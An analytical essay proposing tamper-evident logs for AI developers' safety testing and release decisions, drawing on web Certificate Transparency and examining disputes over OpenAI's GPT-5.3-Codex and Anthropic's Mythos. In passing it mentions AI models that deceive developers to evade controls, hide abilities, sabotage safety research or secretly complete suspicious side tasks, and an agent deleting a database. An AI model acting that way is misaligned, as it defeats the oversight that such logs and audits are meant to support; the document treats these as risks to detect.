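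Suppose a developer tests a model five times, gets one alarming result and reports only the other four. In a government registry, officials would see the four results and the public would see only that the model was registered. Officials could fine the company if they learned of the fifth result, but they could not tell from the entry that it existed. Anyone could read the four results in a public log, but the fifth would still be missing. A confidential auditor would have the best chance of finding it, by examining the testing system's records and questioning staff, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's summary.

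If the developer recorded all five results in a public log and later removed the alarming one, anyone who had saved an earlier tree head could detect the removal. If the results were in a registry instead, only officials who had kept the earlier version could detect it, and an auditor who arrived after the change might never learn of it.

| Proposal | What it records | Who can read it | What makes it hard to falsify | Penalty | What exists |
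|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trails, 2020 | Steps from design to accidents | Auditors and regulators | Left to standards bodies | None | A recommendation |
| National registry, 2024 | Model details and test results | Officials; the public sees only whether a model is registered | Threat of fines | Fines and limits on using unregistered models | Simpler registries |
| Lifecycle audit trail, 2026 | Test runs, approvals and waivers | Left open | Hash chain, with outside copies optional | None | A Python library |
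| CA decision logs | Reasons for issuing a certificate | Anyone | Merkle trees and signatures | None of its own | A proposal |
| Frontier AI audits, 2026 | Auditors' findings | The company, some regulators; the public gets a summary | Access to files, interviews and repeated tests | Unfavourable findings, possible loss of government sales | Early level 1 audits |
| Tang's three steps, 2026 | Model identity and test transcripts | Outsiders, with full checks after the model's release | Hashes, protected hardware and escrow | None | Small trials of similar hardware |

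### What the working tools record

Ojewale and colleagues' Python library can record a company's decision to release a model. Most other working tools record the actions of AI agents, which is easier because the software running an agent can write each entry automatically.

Some designs copy CT directly. PunkGo, by Zhang, uses a CT-style log to record the actions an agent takes on a computer. *Atlas* (2025) uses an append-only Merkle tree to store signed records of the datasets used to build a model and of each change made to it. Each stage of development has its own tree, linked to the one before, so a user's software can trace a model back to its sources. Neither design was meant to record whether a company should have released a model.

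*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tool for investigating what an agent did, for example after it deleted a company's database. For each action, the tool records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved and what the action changed. It groups the entries into Merkle trees and posts a hash for each group on a public blockchain. This costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions when each group holds 100. In tests, the tool detected every altered, deleted or reordered entry and every split view.

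The tool does not try to guarantee a complete record, so any action that never reaches the recorder will be missing from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain most useful when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. If they have, a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that records whether a policy allowed each request to an AI system. The user gets a signed receipt and can later demand the matching log entry, much as a browser can with an SCT. Beshane rebuilt the software after the first version failed to reproduce its published performance figures.

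The new version can issue receipts before or after it has safely stored the entry. It handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it didn't wait for storage, and about 240 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds when it did. The slower mode would easily be fast enough for an AI safety log, because developers approve releases far less often than agents make requests. However, Beshane's system has no public log or outside witnesses, so its operator could still create a split view or drop requests before signing a batch.

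## 2025 and 2026: dated safety duties, and which breaches a program could find

The rules for website certificates are so exact that a program can check most of them just by reading the certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on the industry's common rules, limits certificates issued since 15 March 2026 to 200 days. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* define a day as 86,400 seconds and count any extra time as another day, so a certificate valid for 200 days and one second breaks the rule.

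AI developers' safety commitments are rarely this exact, but since 2025, laws and company policies have set deadlines for some of them. A program could check whether developers met those deadlines if they logged the event that started each one and the action that fulfilled it.

### Linting certificates

A program that checks certificates against the rules is called a linter. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced a linter, ZLint, and ran it on 240 million certificates. ZLint's 220 checks cover about 95% of the clauses on certificates in the Baseline Requirements and 90% of those in RFC 5280, a general internet standard. One check reports an error if a certificate's version number isn't 3.

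ZLint reports an error when a CA violates a "must" in a standard and a warning when it violates a "should". Each check has a starting date, because new rules usually don't apply to older certificates.

Kumar and colleagues counted every certificate with an error as misissued, even if the mistake was only in the formatting:

| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
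| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The share of faulty certificates fell more than 500-fold, but their number fell only about 12-fold. The rest of the improvement came from growth in the total number of certificates, mostly at large CAs that made very few mistakes. Let's Encrypt had 37 million valid certificates in July 2017, and 13 of them contained errors. Nearly half of the issuing organisations, most of them small, had errors in at least 10% of their certificates. Eighteen organisations had errors in every certificate, including Nestlé, which had left the same required statement out of all 968.

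Among certificate authorities (CAs) that had issued more than 100,000 certificates, those with more errors were also more likely to lose browsers' trust. For small CAs, the error rate was unrelated to how much people discussed them on Mozilla's mailing list, so the linter flagged careless CAs that human reviewers had mostly overlooked.

Automated checks also led researchers to accuse some CAs wrongly. According to an erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, a bug in the software that reads certificates put D-Trust and two other organisations on a list of the worst offenders. A faulty length check put four more, including Microsec, on another list. D-Trust and Microsec reported the problems, and the researchers corrected both the lists and ZLint. An AI developer accused on the basis of a program's results would need the same chance to examine the program and reply.

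A linter can't detect whether the CA checked that the applicant controlled the domain. The fraudulent Google certificate from DigiNotar could have been perfectly formatted.

### Checking before signing

At first, people mainly used linters to find bad certificates that CAs had already issued. In spring 2024, experiments led by Chrome's root program found widespread misissuance, according to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*. That June, CAs and browser makers voted to require linting before a CA signs a certificate, with 25 CAs and three browser makers in favour and none against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC-75*, 2024).

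The rule took effect on 15 March 2025. A CA can sign a draft of the certificate with a dummy key that no browser trusts, run the linter on the draft, and correct any errors before signing the real certificate. Cost was hardly an obstacle, since the tools are free and ZLint could check 327,000 certificates an hour on a single processor core.

People who track deadlines by hand make mistakes that a program would avoid. Google normally adds a new CT log to Chrome's list after monitoring it for 30 days. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reports that in 2025 somebody set the timer for two logs to 70 days, so Google added them 40 days late. The delay contributed to 16 CAs issuing faulty certificates that winter.

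### Deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that Illinois had adopted a similar approach.

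The European Union's Code of Practice describes how developers can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories were expected to follow it from August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, sets out most of the deadlines below.

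| Source | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days |
| SB 53 | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose to an authority within 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Regular schedule | Summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
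| SB 53 | An employee's anonymous internal report of a danger or violation | Update the employee every month |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | Report within 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious incident | Report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU Code | Incident still unresolved | Send an interim report at least every four weeks |
| EU Code | Incident resolved | Send a final report within 60 days |
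| Anthropic's policy | Previous Risk Report | Publish the next within three to six months |

The EU Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These deadlines are often less exact than a certificate's lifetime because the event that starts them is vaguely defined. Suppose a monitoring program flags an incident on 1 May, an employee reads the alert on 4 May, and the company confirms the incident on 10 May. The 15-day deadline falls on 16, 19 or 25 May, depending on which of these events counts as discovery.

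Someone also has to decide whether the event was a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can count as one, but not if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

### Sorting the duties

A program could check compliance with some duties using only dates from the log. It could check others once someone defines a term, and a third group depends on expert judgement.

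| Duty | Can a program check it? | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: interim reports every four weeks | Yes | Dates of the reports and of the incident's resolution |
| SB 53: summaries every three months | Yes | Dates of the summaries, and any other schedule the developer has chosen |
| Anthropic: Risk Reports every three to six months | Yes | Publication dates |
| SB 53: incident report within 15 days | After one definition | The moment of discovery |
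| EU Code: 20 business days for evaluators before release (recommended) | After one definition | Which days count |
| Anthropic: publish a discussion within 30 days of "determining" that an internal model is in scope | After one definition | When the determination has to happen |
| OpenAI: sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with High capability | No | A judgement of what is sufficient |
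| EU Code: adequate access for evaluators | No | A judgement of what is adequate |

Even the yes answers depend on the developer's having logged the event that starts the clock.

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. That left 16 business days before the release, or 15 if the definition excludes 11 November, a holiday in the United States and France. Both figures fall short of the 20 business days the EU Code recommends, but the Code does not require that period, and other evaluators may have had longer.

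Checking a rule may require expert judgment even when the rule includes numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if the rate of progress doubled and automation was plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice the rate, a year's progress would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A program could compare the two figures, but experts would have to estimate them and judge how much of the change was due to automation.

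Many commitments have no numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. They add that if a company doesn't explain the changes to its framework, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or weakens the framework. A program could find every changed sentence but not assess the reason for the change.

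### A log with nine entries

Suppose a developer logs the whole process for one model. The dates and results are invented, and short codes stand in for the full hashes.

| No. | Date | Entry | Framework | Model | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Framework | v4 | – | Hash of the published rules |
| 2 | 2 March | Model | – | A4 | Hash of the model, its filters and its tools |
| 3 | 3 March | Evaluation plan | v4 | A4 | One cybersecurity test and one biology test |
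| 4 | 8 March | Run | v4 | A4 | Cybersecurity test, 41% |
| 5 | 10 March | Run | v4 | A4 | Biology test, 22% |
| 6 | 12 March | Decision | v4 | A4 | Below the High threshold, based on entries 4 and 5 |
| 7 | 13 March | Approval | v4 | A4 | Chief executive approves release |
| 8 | 16 March | Release | v4 | B9 | Model available to the public |
| 9 | 10 April | Report | v4 | B9 | System card |

A program could then apply five rules:

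1. The decision uses the newest framework in the log at that time.
2. Every test in the plan has a run between the plan and the decision.
3. The approval comes after the decision and before the release.
4. The plan, runs, decision, approval and release all refer to the same model.
5. The report appears within 30 days of the release.

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | framework(6) = framework(1), with no newer framework in entries 2 to 5 | v4 = v4: pass |
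| 2 | tests(3) are all among tests(4) and tests(5) | Both tests present: pass |
| 3 | 6 < 7 < 8 | Correct order: pass |
| 4 | model(3) = model(4) = model(5) = model(6) = model(7) = model(8) | A4 ≠ B9: breach |
| 5 | date(9) − date(8) ≤ 30 days | 25 days: pass |

The developer tested and approved model A4 but released B9. It might have retrained the model after the approval to fix a small fault, or changed a filter. The breach means that no test or approval in the log applies to B9, not that B9 is dangerous. The developer could test B9 now and add the results to the log, but everyone could still see that the release came first.

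The developer could also check the first four rules just before the release, as CAs now do with linters before signing. Its release software would compute the hash of the model it was about to publish and stop if it differed from the approved model's hash. The fifth rule can be checked only after the release.

An outsider checking the log has to use the time each entry was added, because the developer could backdate the entry itself, as WoSign did with certificates.

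### What the five rules would miss

The second rule does not cover tests that the developer ran before it logged the plan. A developer could run ten tests in February, log a plan that includes only the two on which the model looked safest, repeat those two in March, and pass.

The same rule could raise a false alarm. In early 2026 OpenAI tested one of its models on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 challenges that involve breaking into web applications. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI ran only 34 of them because of technical problems. If OpenAI had logged a plan to run all 40, a program would have reported six missing runs. A reader would then have to decide whether the explanation was good enough, much as browser makers do with CAs' incident reports.

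Each rule in the program would also need a starting date, like ZLint's checks, because developers often revise their frameworks.

### Which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set thresholds on three tests, including CVE-Bench, and this was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High capability, but treated it that way as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

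A program could have checked that step, but the dispute was about which safeguards had to follow. In the card, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" and described protections against people who might use the model for attacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against misalignment, which means a model working against its developer's intentions, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research.

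Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if High capability in cybersecurity came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

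The two readings differ by one condition:

```
Midas Project:
  IF High in cybersecurity
  THEN misalignment safeguards required

OpenAI:
  IF High in cybersecurity AND long-range autonomy
  THEN misalignment safeguards required
```

A program could apply either version. Only the first version requires the safeguards if the model counts as High but lacks long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had written the rule as a program before testing the model, it would have had to choose one version.

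The second version also depends on a judgement about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the opinions of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new model lacked this ability.

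OpenAI said it had used the system card to clarify the ambiguous wording. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

A log could have shown when OpenAI adopted its reading. If an entry from before the cybersecurity tests already contained the condition about autonomy, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI had added it in order to release the model. If the condition first appeared after the model had passed the three thresholds, critics would have a stronger case. The log could also have shown which substitute tests OpenAI ran and when the Safety Advisory Group gave its opinion. It could not have settled which reading was correct or whether those tests were good enough.

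California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question returned that July, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported doubts about whether OpenAI had properly put in place its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. A log entry for each safeguard could show when OpenAI switched it on, but experts would have to test whether it worked.

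The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards they are judged by. A program that checked those standards would have the same weakness. If OpenAI wrote the condition about autonomy clearly into its next framework, the program would report no breach, even if the change made the models no safer.

### The missing date in the Mythos dispute

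Anthropic first made Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect the same day. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model publicly and published a discussion of its risks.

The policy required such a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic's "determining" that a model in internal use was in scope, meaning that it could pose significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research was always in scope.

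*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a forum post, points out that the policy didn't say when the determination had to happen. Nor did Anthropic state plainly whether it had ever made one. The outcome depends on that date:

| Date of the determination | Last day to publish | Was 7 April late? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 25 or 26 March | Yes |
| 8 March | 6 or 7 April | By a day, or not at all |
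| 9 March | 7 or 8 April | No |
| Never | None | No |

There are two possible deadlines because the policy doesn't specify whether the day of the determination counts as the first of the 30 days. The web's rules avoid this ambiguity by defining a day in seconds.

Anthropic's position is known only from its own documents. Its system card presents the April discussion as the one its policy requires when it releases a "significantly more capable" model. That duty is separate and has no 30-day period. Anthropic also judged the risk from misalignment in Mythos to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It could argue that a very low risk is not significant, so the model was not in scope while only its staff used it. The forum post's author considered the 30-day question unclear. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that the author consulted, rated a breach as more likely.

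Anthropic had reviewed Mythos's alignment before giving staff access. A comment in *joanv's shortform* argues that Anthropic must therefore already have suspected how capable the model was. That seems plausible, but Anthropic could have suspected this without having determined that the model posed significant risks.

A log could have removed most of the uncertainty if the policy had required Anthropic to record whether a new model was in scope before staff could use it. If Anthropic had recorded a yes on 24 February, the April discussion would have been late. A no would have given critics a dated judgement to dispute, and a missing entry would itself have been a breach. Without this requirement, the log would contain the start of internal use and the publication 42 days later, and a program couldn't tell whether the publication was late.

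The program would also have needed the right version of the policy. On 2 April, five days before the announcement, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced version 3.0. According to the forum post, the new version changed the baseline for judging an internal model's risks from public models to models in an earlier Risk Report. The change came too late to affect a deadline in March, but it could have affected a determination made in April.

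### What counts as a public release

The forum post's author thought the case for a breach of the other duty was stronger. That duty required Anthropic to publish the discussion when it "publicly" deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Some outside companies had used Mythos for several weeks before 7 April. Anthropic's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations.

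The policy didn't define public deployment, and the answer changes with the definition:

- If it means any use outside Anthropic, the duty began when the first partner got access, and the discussion was weeks late.
- If it means the wider programme announced on 7 April, the discussion was on time.
- If it means access for ordinary members of the public, Anthropic had not publicly deployed the model at all and published the discussion earlier than it had to.

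The post's author preferred the first definition. A commenter found the third more natural and suggested that Anthropic might have copied the relevant passage of the system card from an earlier one. Others replied that the card treated the April release as a public deployment. Logging the date each partner got access would establish how early the model left the company, and a program could then check for a breach if the definition were agreed.

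The Mythos dispute also has a different legal status from the one over Codex. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A late discussion would therefore break the company's promise but not necessarily the law. A program that checked Anthropic's log would have to record which document each duty came from, or it could report a broken promise as a violation of the law.

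## What an AI safety log could keep confidential

A public log could have recorded the dates and decisions at issue in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Mythos. Developers would not agree to publish everything behind those decisions, and some of it would be dangerous to publish. An AI safety log could hide a field only if no reader needs it to detect a breach, which is also the test for hiding names in the web's logs.

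### What developers and governments want to hide

Some findings would help attackers. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, because more than 99% had not been fixed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

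Sometimes even the date of a finding is sensitive. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They also consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. The statement does not explain why the dates are secret, but the researchers may have been testing unreleased models, in which case a date would show roughly when a model with this ability existed.

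Developers also like to keep a new model's existence secret. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it, and competitors would have learned about it in February from a public log entry with the model's name.

Evaluators want to hide test questions from developers, who could otherwise train their models on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that summer with questions Google could not see. Google sent its encrypted model, and AVERI its encrypted questions, to protected hardware that ran only after both had approved the setup. However, AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the hardware. Google received a confidential report, and no score was made public.

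Trade secrets are the most common reason Anthropic withholds information from its published risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic removed from the first report: technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed.

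### Why a hash needs a salt

A developer can publish a hash of a secret now and the secret later, and anyone can then check that the two match. But a plain hash doesn't hide a short entry such as a test score. There are only 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0%, so a reader can hash them all and see which one matches. For the same reason, a plain hash wouldn't have hidden common website names.

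The toy hash from the earlier example, which multiplies an entry by 7 and keeps the last two digits, has the same problem. In the nine-entry log, the model scored 41% on the cybersecurity test. Since 7 × 41 is 287, the hash is 87. No other whole number below 100 gives 87, so anyone who knows how the hash is calculated can work out the score from it.

The developer can prevent this by adding a salt, a random number that it keeps secret until it reveals the entry. Suppose the toy hash also adds 9 times the salt. With a score of 41 and a salt of 53, the calculation is 7 × 41 + 9 × 53 = 764, and the hash is 64. A reader who sees 64 can't work out the score, because every possible score gives 64 with some salt. For example, a score of 22 with a salt of 90 also gives 64.

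With the toy hash, the developer could later claim that the score had been 22. Finding a second score and salt that produce the same hash is infeasible with SHA-256. Guessing the salt is also infeasible, because a 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

### Revealing one field

The developer can give each field its own salt and combine the field hashes in a small Merkle tree. Here the number 14 stands for the model, 27 for the name of the test and 63 for its settings, such as the number of attempts allowed:

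```
entry hash                      37
                          /            \
                    93                      51
                 /      \                /      \
field hashes   22        18            64        94
salts          36        81            53        17
fields         14        27            41        63
             model      test         score    settings
```

The public log contains only the entry hash, 37. To reveal the score, the developer publishes 41, its salt 53, and the neighbouring hashes 94 and 93. A reader then checks three steps:

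1. The score and its salt: 7 × 41 + 9 × 53 = 764, which leaves 64.
2. The neighbour 94 is on the right: 3 × 64 + 7 × 94 + 1 = 851, which leaves 51.
3. The neighbour 93 is on the left: 3 × 93 + 7 × 51 + 1 = 637, which leaves 37.

The reader now knows that the score was in the entry from the start, but learns nothing about the model, the test or the settings. If the settings had no salt, the reader could guess them from their hash. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could get all four fields and their salts on the first day.

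A developer that could choose which fields to reveal might mislead readers, for example by revealing a score without the test settings needed to interpret it. It could also log two hashes for the same test, one for a score of 41% and one for 22%, and later reveal the record behind whichever one suited it. But the other hash would remain in the log, and readers could ask what it was. The log's rules would therefore have to specify which fields the developer must reveal together, and when.

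The developer must also keep the salts. If it loses or deletes one, nobody can confirm what the entry said.

### A ledger of software flaws

Anthropic already publishes hashes in this way for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Each entry in its ledger is a hash of one finding's details. The public sees only the hash and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw, and more details follow in stages. According to a description on the software security site Openwall (2026), the ledger had up to 1,611 entries in May, and Anthropic withheld the project's name and the type of flaw until the project had fixed the flaw.

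The date in each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure only that the hash existed by the time they saw it. With an append-only log, anyone could use a saved tree head to check that the hash existed by the time the tree head was saved.

### What the number and timing of entries reveal

Hashes hide what an entry contains, but not that it exists. Competitors could infer from a burst of new test entries that a release is near. If a developer logged every task its AI agents carried out, the number of hashes would show how much AI labour the company was using. In an online forum discussion of this problem, one participant worried that a drop in activity when employees were offline would also show how closely people had to supervise the agents.

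Another participant suggested mixing in hashes of random strings, or publishing one commitment every 50 milliseconds whether or not anything had happened. Each commitment would cover the current state of a private log without revealing its size. If the company later had to disclose an incident, it could reveal the relevant entries and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had been in the log and that the log had only been added to. An ordinary inclusion proof would reveal the log's approximate size, because the proof gets longer as the log grows. The participant offered only a sketch and had asked ChatGPT whether it was feasible.

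The first participant agreed that this would probably hide the activity but still thought publishing less was safer, because a company might leak something it had not anticipated. Attackers could also target old hashes if somebody broke the hash function. A salt much longer than the hash would help, because many combinations of content and salt would then give the same hash, and even unlimited computing power could not show which was the original. But a developer that could break the function could present false content that matches an old hash.

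A company that published one commitment every 50 milliseconds would publish about 1.7 million a day. That might suit a record of agents' work, but it would defeat part of the purpose of an AI safety log, because readers who can't tell how many entries are real can't ask about the ones the developer never opened. Adding random strings that look like real entries would cause the same problem. A developer could hide the volume of its agents' work and still let readers count its evaluations and approvals, which are far fewer.

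The exact date of a finding is easier to hide. If the log published new entries once a week, outsiders would not learn the day. However, the developer could change or reorder that week's entries before publishing them, so longer intervals make the log weaker evidence. Weekly publication also would not have been enough for the cryptography findings if the companies wanted to hide even the month.

### What the law lets developers remove

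SB 53 requires a developer with revenue above the law's threshold to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and its justification in the published version, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

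These rules would fit a log of salted hashes quite well. The developer would have to keep both the text and the salts for five years, and anyone with a right to see the original could check that it had not changed. But the law requires only summaries, so a developer doesn't have to explain a test run that it left out.

In a legal commentary on SB 53, Martinez (2025) notes that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers often evaluate their models using other companies' confidential material, which their contracts forbid them to disclose. A public log would raise the same problem unless its rules for hiding fields covered material from outside the company.

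Illinois copied California's redaction rule and added an outside check. From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the act exempts any full version that reaches the state from public-records requests.

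### Reviewers who saw the full version

Since 2025, METR has compared the full versions of Anthropic's reports with the public ones. In its first review, it considered what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected METR's own disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place, which assured readers that nothing was missing elsewhere in the text. At METR's request, Anthropic added a summary of some of the removed material about how its models differed in capability.

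The second comparison was more critical of the labels. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, covers five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the fifth label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

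Information left out of the report without a mark may have mattered more than the marked omissions. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. METR did not review whether each piece of information it received privately should have been in the report.

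METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows the limits of checking redactions. The section had no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, mainly a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested a higher risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

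METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. If Anthropic had logged salted hashes of all 16 answers before following up, a reviewer could have compared the original answers with the final count without making any employee's answer public.

A reviewer also has to keep secret what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and the strictest keeps information from most of METR's own staff. In return for access to the survey evidence, METR let Anthropic redact or veto its review. Anthropic did neither, but METR wants to stop offering the veto and allow only redactions. If a developer did block a review, a public hash of the original would at least show that the review existed.

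### Sorting the fields

The five rules for the nine-entry log show which fields have to stay visible. One rule requires comparing the model in each entry. If each entry hashed the model with a separate salt, two hashes of the same model would differ and the comparison would be impossible. The developer could give each model a random label and use it in every entry about that model. To stop the developer from putting the same label on a different model, each entry would also need a salted hash of the model's files, which an auditor could check.

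| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the log and time added | Public | Shows the order of events |
| Type of entry, such as a run or an approval | Public | A program needs it to find missing steps |
| Framework version | Public | The developer publishes the framework anyway |
| Model | Public random label; name and files hashed until release | Readers can match entries without learning the name |
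| Test | Public random label; name hashed until release | Readers can match each run to the plan |
| Score and settings | Hashed, then revealed together | The score is misleading without the settings |
| Test questions | Hashed until the evaluator stops using them | Developers could train on them |
| Reasons for a decision | Hashed; auditors see the full text | May contain trade secrets |
| Model weights and working attacks | Withheld | Readers need no copy to check the log |

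### Whether hashes tell the public anything

Anthropic's ledger partly answers the objection that the public would learn almost nothing from a log full of hashes, while a developer could use it to call itself transparent. About five months after the project began, the security company VulnCheck used the ledger to count 202 flaws fixed, 245 findings withdrawn, 2,096 reported to maintainers but not confirmed as fixed, and 191 apparently not yet reported. It concluded that fewer than one in ten of the findings had reached a maintainer. VulnCheck was able to make this useful criticism without the details of any unfixed flaw.

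But most of those figures came from the status that Anthropic shows beside each hash. The hashes alone would have given VulnCheck only a total. In an earlier post, VulnCheck complained that the ledger lacked severity scores. It also complained that the 90-day publication window, the 45-day wait after a fix and the extensions made it hard to tell when Anthropic had to reveal an entry.

A log of evaluations can be informative even if it reveals only how many there were. According to research cited by MINT Research, Meta privately tested 27 model variants before releasing Llama 4. If Meta had logged a hash for each, readers would have known that any published result was one of 27 and could have asked about the other 26, though they would still have needed someone with the power to make Meta answer.

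The log would be more useful if each hashed entry had a fixed date by which the developer must reveal its contents. A program could then list every entry still hidden after its date, just as it could list late reports. Without such a date, the developer could hide an embarrassing result indefinitely without breaking any rule.

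## Who would watch an AI safety log

Site owners can spot a false certificate in the web's logs because they know which certificates they ordered, and they have a reason to look because a false one harms them. They can still miss one, as Cloudflare did.

An AI safety log would have no reader equivalent to the site owner, who checks a Certificate Transparency log for certificates that shouldn't be there. The most serious breach in an AI safety log would be a missing entry, for a test that the developer ran but didn't record. Finding the gap would require a complete list of the developer's tests, which only the developer has.

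Few outsiders have a strong reason to watch an AI safety log. A hidden test result harms nobody in particular until the model causes damage, and the victims may be people who never used the model.

Several groups could still do part of the work:

| Group | What it knows | Why it might look | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy groups | Published rules, results and dates | To put pressure on developers | Donors |
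| Researchers who score companies | Published documents and survey answers | To inform policy and the public | Universities and donors |
| Outside evaluators | The tests they ran themselves | To protect their reputation | Donors or the developer |
| Employees | The tests and decisions they took part in | Concern about a danger | The developer |
| Rival developers | What thorough testing involves | To catch a competitor cheating | The rivals |
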